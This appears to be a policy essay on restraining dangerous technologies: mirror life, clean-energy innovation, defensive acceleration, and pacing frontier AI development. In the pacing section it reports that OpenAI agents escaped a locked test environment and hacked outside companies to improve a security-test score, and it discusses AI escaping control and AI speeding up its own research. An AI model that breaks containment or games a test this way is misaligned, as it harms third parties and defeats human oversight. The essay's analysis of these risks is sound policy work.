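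Two fields that nobody wants to stop are also making mirror life easier to create. Chemists are building larger mirror molecules, and biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary living cell from scratch. Someone with a full set of mirror parts and a working method for building a cell could try to combine them. Mirror life may therefore become steadily easier to attempt even if no one works on it directly, which is coupling in Bostrom's sense.

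The consensus depends on a danger that nobody can test directly. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the danger in the BBC article, saying that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work on mirror cells. Funders are now supporting experiments on these points that don't involve making the organism. If the results favoured Perrin, support for a moratorium would probably weaken.

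Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Two years of restraint are not much of a test, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway. So far, the warning has turned funders and leading scientists away from trying to build one before much money or many careers depended on it.

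### What lists of restraint leave out

Heritable editing and mirror life, for which demand was weak, have stayed on hold so far, while the moratorium on recombinant DNA, which almost every molecular biologist wanted to use, ended within months. Three cases are too few to show whether restraint works when few people want a technology, or whether the moratoria had very little effect and people would have left those two technologies alone anyway.

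Larger collections of cases might show how often restraint works, but they have a selection problem. Suppose people seriously try to hold back 100 technologies that others want, and succeed for at least 20 years in 30 cases. Historians will notice nearly all of the 70 failures, because the technologies exist. They may find only ten of the successes, because an abandoned project often leaves no product and few records. Restraint then seems to work in about 10 of 80 cases, or 12.5%, when the true figure is 30%.

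The historians could just as easily make the opposite error. If they also count as successes 20 technologies that hardly anyone wanted, the figure rises to 30 of 100. The two errors happen to cancel out exactly in this invented example, and nobody could tell that from the list.

Matthijs Maas argues in the essay *Paths Untaken* that restraint is more common than people assume. His long list of candidate cases gives this some support, but each case still needs evidence that somebody wanted the technology and could have built it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to address this by looking for "resisted technological temptations", cases where people had strong incentives to go ahead with a technology and didn't.

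Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, gives the example of a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and, in some people, lasting heart damage. In a trial in the 1960s, several vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was supposed to prevent. A 1979 US regulation effectively blocked such vaccines until the government withdrew it in 2006. Work on other vaccines continued, but there is still no licensed vaccine against this bacterium.

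Weak demand and scientific difficulty probably explain a good part of the decades-long delay that the regulation appears to have caused. The infection kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but most of the deaths are in poorer countries, so companies had little commercial reason to develop the vaccine even without the regulation. Researchers began a new human trial around 1999, while the regulation was still in force, and two decades after its repeal there is still no vaccine.

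A better collection would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every experiment that a scientific committee flagged as dangerous in a given year, and follow each one. It would record who wanted each technology, who could have built it and when they stopped. For cases still open, such as mirror life, it would record only how long restraint has lasted.

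## Making a safer substitute cheaper

Moratoria have held up best for technologies that few people wanted. When demand is strong, a government can instead try to make a safer substitute so cheap, or the risky technology so expensive, that customers and inventors choose to switch. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from clean energy.

### How inventors choose what to work on

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy with a "clean" and a "dirty" technology. Scientists work on whichever one they expect to pay better. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, the expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

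(p_c ÷ p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c ÷ L_d) × (A_c ÷ A_d)

Here *p* is the price of what each sector produces, *L* is the number of workers in each sector (which sets the size of the market for new machines), and *A* is how advanced each technology already is. The share of income spent on machines, *α*, is about a third. Higher prices draw inventors to the lagging technology, because its products are scarce, while past knowledge draws them to the more advanced technology, because the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine. Market size can favor either technology.

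The outcome depends on how easily one technology can replace the other, which is the elasticity of substitution from the earlier production function, here written ε. Prices and market sizes follow from how advanced the technologies are, so the formula reduces to roughly

relative profit = (A_c ÷ A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Suppose the clean technology starts out half as advanced as the dirty one, and a government subsidises clean research until it is 25% ahead. Without the subsidy, clean research would earn this much for every $1 from dirty research:

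| State of the clean technology | Close substitutes (ε = 3) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as advanced | $0.40 | $1.26 |
| Equally advanced | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 25% ahead | $1.35 | $0.93 |

When the clean technology is a close substitute for the dirty one, the government at first has to multiply the profits of clean research by about 2.5. Once the clean technology is 25% ahead, inventors prefer it even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end.

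Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary subsidy has no effect on the long-run direction of research when two technologies are complements. For example, gas plants complement wind farms by running when there is no wind. Better wind farms make this backup power scarcer and more valuable, so inventors go back to improving gas plants until the two technologies are level again.

Even with substitutes, the subsidy may have to last a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a technology improves by 2% a year when all the scientists work on it. At that rate, a clean technology that starts half as advanced as the dirty one needs 35 years to catch up, and each year of delay adds another year of subsidy.

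Dirty production can also keep growing after every scientist has moved to clean technology. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, this happens if the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty inputs (ε) is between 1 and 1.5, assuming machines' share of production (α) is a third. In their simulations, clean energy supplies 90% of the total within 30 years if ε is 10, but takes over 100 years to reach that share if ε is 3, even when all research switches immediately.

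### Cars, carbon permits and refrigerants

*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of this research, finds ample evidence that invention responds to energy prices. Whether the dirty technology slows down varies from case to case.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre et al., 2016) studied 3,412 holders of car patents from 1986 to 2005. It counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and combustion engines as dirty, and included only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, which screens out most trivial ones. Oil costs about the same everywhere, but fuel taxes differ between countries, so the study calculated a separate fuel price for each patent holder, giving more weight to the countries where it had sought patents before 1986.

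When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to keep patenting the same kind of technology. Those with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents filed almost 6% more new dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, clean knowledge did not catch up with dirty knowledge until well after 2030. With a permanent 40% price rise, it caught up in 2020.

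The effect on dirty patents is less certain. When Aghion and colleagues started the analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, a 10% higher price was still associated with 8% more clean patents, but the fall in dirty patents shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. Public research subsidies had no significant effect on either kind. They were associated with more patents on fuel-saving combustion engines, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency, so a subsidy can end up improving the technology it was meant to replace.

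The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires large plants to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Low-carbon patents from regulated firms rose 125% in the next five years, compared with 65% for other firms, but the regulated firms were unusual to begin with. Because the rules apply to plants above a certain size, one company can be regulated while a very similar one is not. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this to make a fairer comparison, matching 3,428 regulated firms to unregulated ones in the same country and industry, with similar sales and patent histories.

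The carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2% in the matched firms and by 9.1% across all regulated firms. But regulated firms hold few of Europe's patents, so Europe's total low-carbon patenting rose by less than 1%. The market explains only about 2% of the surge in low-carbon patents after 2005. The effect may have been small partly because permits were cheap, averaging around €10 a tonne.

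Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that the extra work crowded out other inventions, so their study gives no evidence that dirty research slowed. Emissions fell by an estimated 3–6% in the first three years, mostly because power companies ran their existing gas plants more and their coal plants less. In a separate study of British companies, Calel found that the market had encouraged firms to invent new technology rather than adopt what was already available.

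A ban had much larger effects. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed governments to cutting them. Manufacturers had begun looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981, because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much and saw little sign of regulation.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted patents that mention 14 possible substitutes and compared them with patents for 28 industrial chemicals that are unrelated to ozone and had similar patent trends before 1987. Relative to these chemicals, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400%. Many patents mention several substitutes, so this method counts them more than once. Treating the 14 as a single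 group reduces the estimate to 135%, which is still far more than the carbon market achieved. Scientific papers on the substitutes also increased.

CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade. The fall wasn't due only to cheaper substitutes, because the agreement required cuts and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Some of the early reductions came from recycling CFCs and using less of them. Dugoua notes that the effect on CFC patents is uncertain, because companies had less reason to find new uses for CFCs but more reason to find ways of recycling them. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to phase down.

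### Solar power got cheap and coal carried on

Solar power is the best-known success of subsidising a substitute. Governments paid for much of the early research, and in 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. This created a large market, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from their government, built huge factories to supply it. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2018 that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the decline. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024.

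The 60% depends on how much of the market would have existed without subsidies. For most of that period solar power was too expensive to compete on its own, so it seems fair to credit policy with a large share.

The world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024, when solar supplied about 7% of its electricity. Without solar it would presumably have burned more, but demand for electricity grew enough to use both. Britain, which had also taxed carbon and tightened its pollution rules, closed its last coal power station that year. Cheap solar gave people an alternative to coal, but phasing out coal quickly also took policies against it.

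### Where AI differs from energy

Cheaper solar power can replace coal power because both supply the same grid and most customers don't care which one they use. Safe and dangerous uses of AI often have different customers, so making a safe use cheaper may not reduce demand for a dangerous one. A criminal who wants to hack a bank has no use for a program that repairs the bank's software, even if it's free.

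The model also assumes that the two technologies build on separate knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that better fossil fuel technology doesn't directly improve renewable energy, and their results still hold with some spillover between the two. With AI, the spillover can be very large, as Claude Opus 5's gains in hacking suggest.

In the earlier example, the clean technology starts half as advanced as the dirty one and improves by 2% a year, so it catches up in 35 years. If half of each improvement carries over to the dirty technology, catching up takes 70 years, and the dirty technology becomes twice as advanced in that time. If all of each improvement carries over, the clean technology never catches up, however large the subsidy.

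Governments can sometimes steer two technologies separately even when both rest on the same knowledge. Many CFC substitutes are chemically similar to CFCs, with hydrogen in place of some of the chlorine. Governments could still treat them differently because a laboratory can tell the molecules apart and a factory has to make every tonne. There is no equivalent laboratory test for a finished AI model, and copying one doesn't require a factory.

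The comparison with energy works better for ordinary customers choosing between models. A company that wants a coding assistant rarely needs one that can build exploits, so a model without that skill is a close substitute. Moonshot's cuts left most of the hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but if developers learn to remove it more cleanly, governments could favour the resulting models when they buy software. This might draw investment away from models with dangerous skills, but it wouldn't persuade attackers to switch.

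### Defences that don't have to wait for AI

A defensive technology can work even if nobody switches to a safer substitute. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour the defender, including air filtration, vaccines and secure software. These technologies depend on AI to very different degrees.

Air filtration hardly depends on it at all. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the amount in a well-mixed room settles at a level proportional to

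1 ÷ (number of times per hour that the room's air is cleaned)

If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour, adding a portable filter that cleans it another four times an hour cuts the virus level to a third. This works against any airborne virus, including a new one designed with AI, though it helps less when people stand close together. The equipment has existed for decades. The main obstacle is getting someone to pay for it, because the owner of a building buys the filters while the visitors get most of the benefit. A government could fix that with building rules or bulk purchases, much as Germany did for solar panels.

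Vaccines depend on AI somewhat more, but less than the attention to protein design might suggest. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days, because testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 11 months.

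The design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. AI could help more with a virus from a less familiar family. Even without AI, funders can pay now for prototype vaccines against each major family of viruses, early safety trials and spare factory capacity.

Many serious software flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, as in the FFmpeg example. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. As Google wrote more of its new Android code in such languages, the share of Android's security flaws that involved memory errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This didn't require advanced AI or rewriting all the old code.

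Old code elsewhere is a bigger problem, because banks, hospitals and power companies rely on a lot of it and translating it by hand would be slow and expensive. Proving that a program meets its specification gives even stronger protection, but researchers spent about 20 person-years on the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with under 10,000 lines of code. AI that can translate programs and write proofs would make both far cheaper.

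Better AI probably helps a lot with translating old programs, but as with AI-assisted patching, it also helps attackers. Defenders can still prepare before the next model is released by identifying which old programs matter most and writing tests to check whether a translated version behaves like the original.

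## Slowing AI itself or slowing what it makes possible

People who fear a dangerous use of AI can try to slow AI as a whole or slow something else that the use requires. Which approach will work depends largely on how closely the dangerous use is tied to general AI progress. Most hacking skill seems to come with general coding ability, so delaying it by much would require slowing AI, which would also delay AI's benefits. Building a virus also requires DNA, and building a robot requires motors, both of which a government can control without slowing AI.

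### What a year's delay achieves

The table compares the two approaches. The pass-through values are invented, though roughly in line with the evidence on each field:

| Technology | Pass-through from AI | Effect of a one-year AI delay | Separate input | Pass-through from that input | Effect of a one-year delay to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 0.9 | 11 months | Security tasks in training | 0.1 | 1 month |
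| A dangerous virus, built by a beginner | 0.5 | 6 months | DNA sold without checks | 0.8 | 10 months |
| Household robots | 0.6 | 7 months | Hands and robot recordings | 0.7 | 8 months |

Slowing AI is the only measure that would do much to reduce hacking, but it has broad side effects. It would also delay software-repair tools by about 11 months and a new drug with a pass-through of 0.3 by nearly four months. Checks on DNA orders work better against the virus than slowing AI does, and they require only some paperwork from most biologists. A shortage of robot hands delays useful robots as long as harmful ones, so even an effective control on robots may not be worth having.

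If the beginner needs both good advice and unchecked DNA, they can't make the virus until both are available. Delaying both might therefore delay the virus by 10 months, rather than the 16 months the two delays add up to.

The value of a delay also depends on what people get done in the meantime, and some of that work may need AI too:

extra preparation time = length of the AI delay × (pass-through to the threat − pass-through to the defence)

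Suppose criminals will have strong hacking tools in 12 months, and a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old software. The hospital is exposed for six months. A one-year delay to AI moves the hacking tools to about month 23. If the hospital's staff replace the software without AI, they finish almost five months before the tools arrive. If the same models that power the attacks also do most of the replacing, both dates slip by 11 months and the hospital is still exposed for six months.

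### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not yet calling for one.

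A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden".

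This is a good argument when the defence depends mainly on people, as in the hospital that replaces its software without AI. Slower AI also gives people time to deal with dangers nobody has thought of, whereas DNA checks help only against threats that need DNA. If the worry is that a model will escape human control, there may be no separate input to restrict.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out principles for a law in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier in general. Amodei opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, values the technology's benefits, and thinks companies can build it safely.

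The speed limit would bar a company from using a much stronger new model to help develop future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said this had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests companies can make good use of a delay, though the benefit is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were.

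A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the older model. The earlier pass-through formula applies, where *k* is now the speed-up from the new model:

delay to the next model = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*k*)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
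| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

This assumes that finishing the next model with the old model's help would take longer than the wait. The rule has little effect while AI helps research only slightly, and a much larger one if AI starts to improve itself quickly, which is the case that worries Amodei.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait badly inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. If humanity is six generations of models away from losing control, six waits of 14 days delay that loss by 84 days, assuming, as Häggström does, that no progress happens during the waits. If research continues and each new model doubles the pace of research, the delay is only 42 days. Amodei answers that the wait may get longer, and that even a short wait keeps a new model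 from starting work on its successor immediately.

### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want Amodei to decide what to do about it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that mainly serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Audits and licences do cost a giant company relatively little and could keep a start-up out of the market. In September, Sacks had told the companies to slow down if they thought they should, without asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than an approval system, to keep them careful, according to Constantin's *Trump's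 former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

Liability has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But it works only if a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can pay for it, which is unlikely after a pandemic. The European Union's new liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so a business could not use them to recover its losses from a hack.

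The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to be careful about who writes and enforces the rules, but it doesn't show that a waiting period would fail. Still, the politics look difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. States may act sooner than Congress. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies.

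### Changing institutions instead

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that many of the AI industry's critics make the same mistake as its chief executives in expecting AI capabilities to determine what happens to society. These critics therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but they think the transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations can change. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, to become central.

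Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In medicine, for example, sceptics rightly say that clinical trials will delay new drugs even if AI designs the drugs quickly. Kapoor and colleagues start from this point and ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers. That reform would raise the pass-through from AI to medicine, just as faster laboratory work would.

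Resilience has the advantage of working against any model, including a foreign one or one anybody can download. But if organisations change slowly, so do their defences. A hospital has to find the money, choose a supplier and retrain its staff, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are therefore also an argument for slowing AI until organisations like hospitals catch up. The researchers accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they do not support slowing it just to preserve the status quo.

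### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin calls his programme of speeding up air filters, vaccines and secure software "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. It appeals to people who disagree about AI, because air filters, for example, are useful in any flu season. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin also supported liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. For instance, large AI chips might need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running.

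*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) proposes speeding up protective uses of AI. These include tools that improve forecasts and decisions, help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, or deal with a particular danger, for example by screening for biological threats. Developers can collect the data and build the surrounding software before a good enough model exists. If that model will arrive in month 12 and the other work takes nine months, developers who start now can have the tool ready in month 12, rather than in month 21 if they wait for the model. This doesn't require anyone to slow AI development.

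Nielsen objects that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country's cities, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine could help an army that planned to spread the disease, although he thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. He wants different groups of independent experts to keep re-evaluating such projects as circumstances change.

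This is a bigger problem for some proposals than for others. An air filter is of little use in an attack, but a tool that helps rival governments reach a deal could also help companies fix prices.

Nielsen also explains why markets supply some kinds of safety and neglect others. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. Passengers could see the danger, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. He calls this a "safety loop" and finds that it works badly when the harm is slow, is hard to measure or falls on third parties. The victims of an engineered virus would mostly be people who never bought the AI or the DNA used to make it. Much of the defence would therefore have to be funded publicly or through liability.

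### AI that speeds up AI research

All these plans depend on how fast AI advances, and AI is starting to affect its own pace. If automated research brings the next generation of models forward by a year, the figures in the first table apply in reverse, so hacking tools arrive 11 months early, the virus six months early and the robots seven months early. The hospital that replaces its software without AI doesn't finish any sooner. Delaying AI by a year would then only restore the original schedule. Better AI might also run experiments and design robot hands, which would raise the pass-through in fields where it is now low.

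The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a team from METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff (results summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

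Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually high score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

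However, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

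OpenAI's data suggest that AI progress is accelerating. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company published a record of its models' pretraining loss on its own code, which measures how badly a model predicts code it hasn't seen after the first stage of training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, even though standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't mean that research is seven times faster. The loss figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI, and better prediction of code needn't bring an equal gain in useful skills.

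AI agents are also still uneven researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents write papers on open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

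The evidence favours a real acceleration, though probably less than a doubling across the industry. Its future pace is less certain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, each generation of models would have to keep speeding up work on the next, even if experiments run short of chips or the easy improvements run out. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, there would be little time to rebuild hospital software or reform clinical trials, and pacing AI would matter much more than it does at today's speed.

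OpenAI makes the opposite case in *Research acceleration* (2026), arguing that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and build defences. This is possible, but a company would still have to assign it that work, and people would have to install whatever it produces.

### Rivals

A company that slows down alone delays AI progress by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If the leader stops for 12 months and that rival is three months behind, the next advance comes three months late. Companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. Anthropic chose to wait 14 days itself but recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90.

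Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good practices attract talented staff and competitors copy them to keep up. He says this has almost always worked when new recruits told the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. It seems most likely to work for practices that don't put a company at much of a disadvantage. A company that adopts a long waiting period could lose its lead, so competitors have a strong reason not to follow.

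Controls on separate inputs face the same problem, as the American limits on stem cell funding did. If one country restricted robot parts, factories elsewhere could keep making them. Defence is less exposed to competition, because a hospital with secure software is safer even if other countries don't secure theirs. But a company that pays for better security may lose business to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

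Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while working with China on safety. A larger American lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but it would also give China less reason to join, since joining could mean agreeing to stay behind. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is still far from an agreement on pace.
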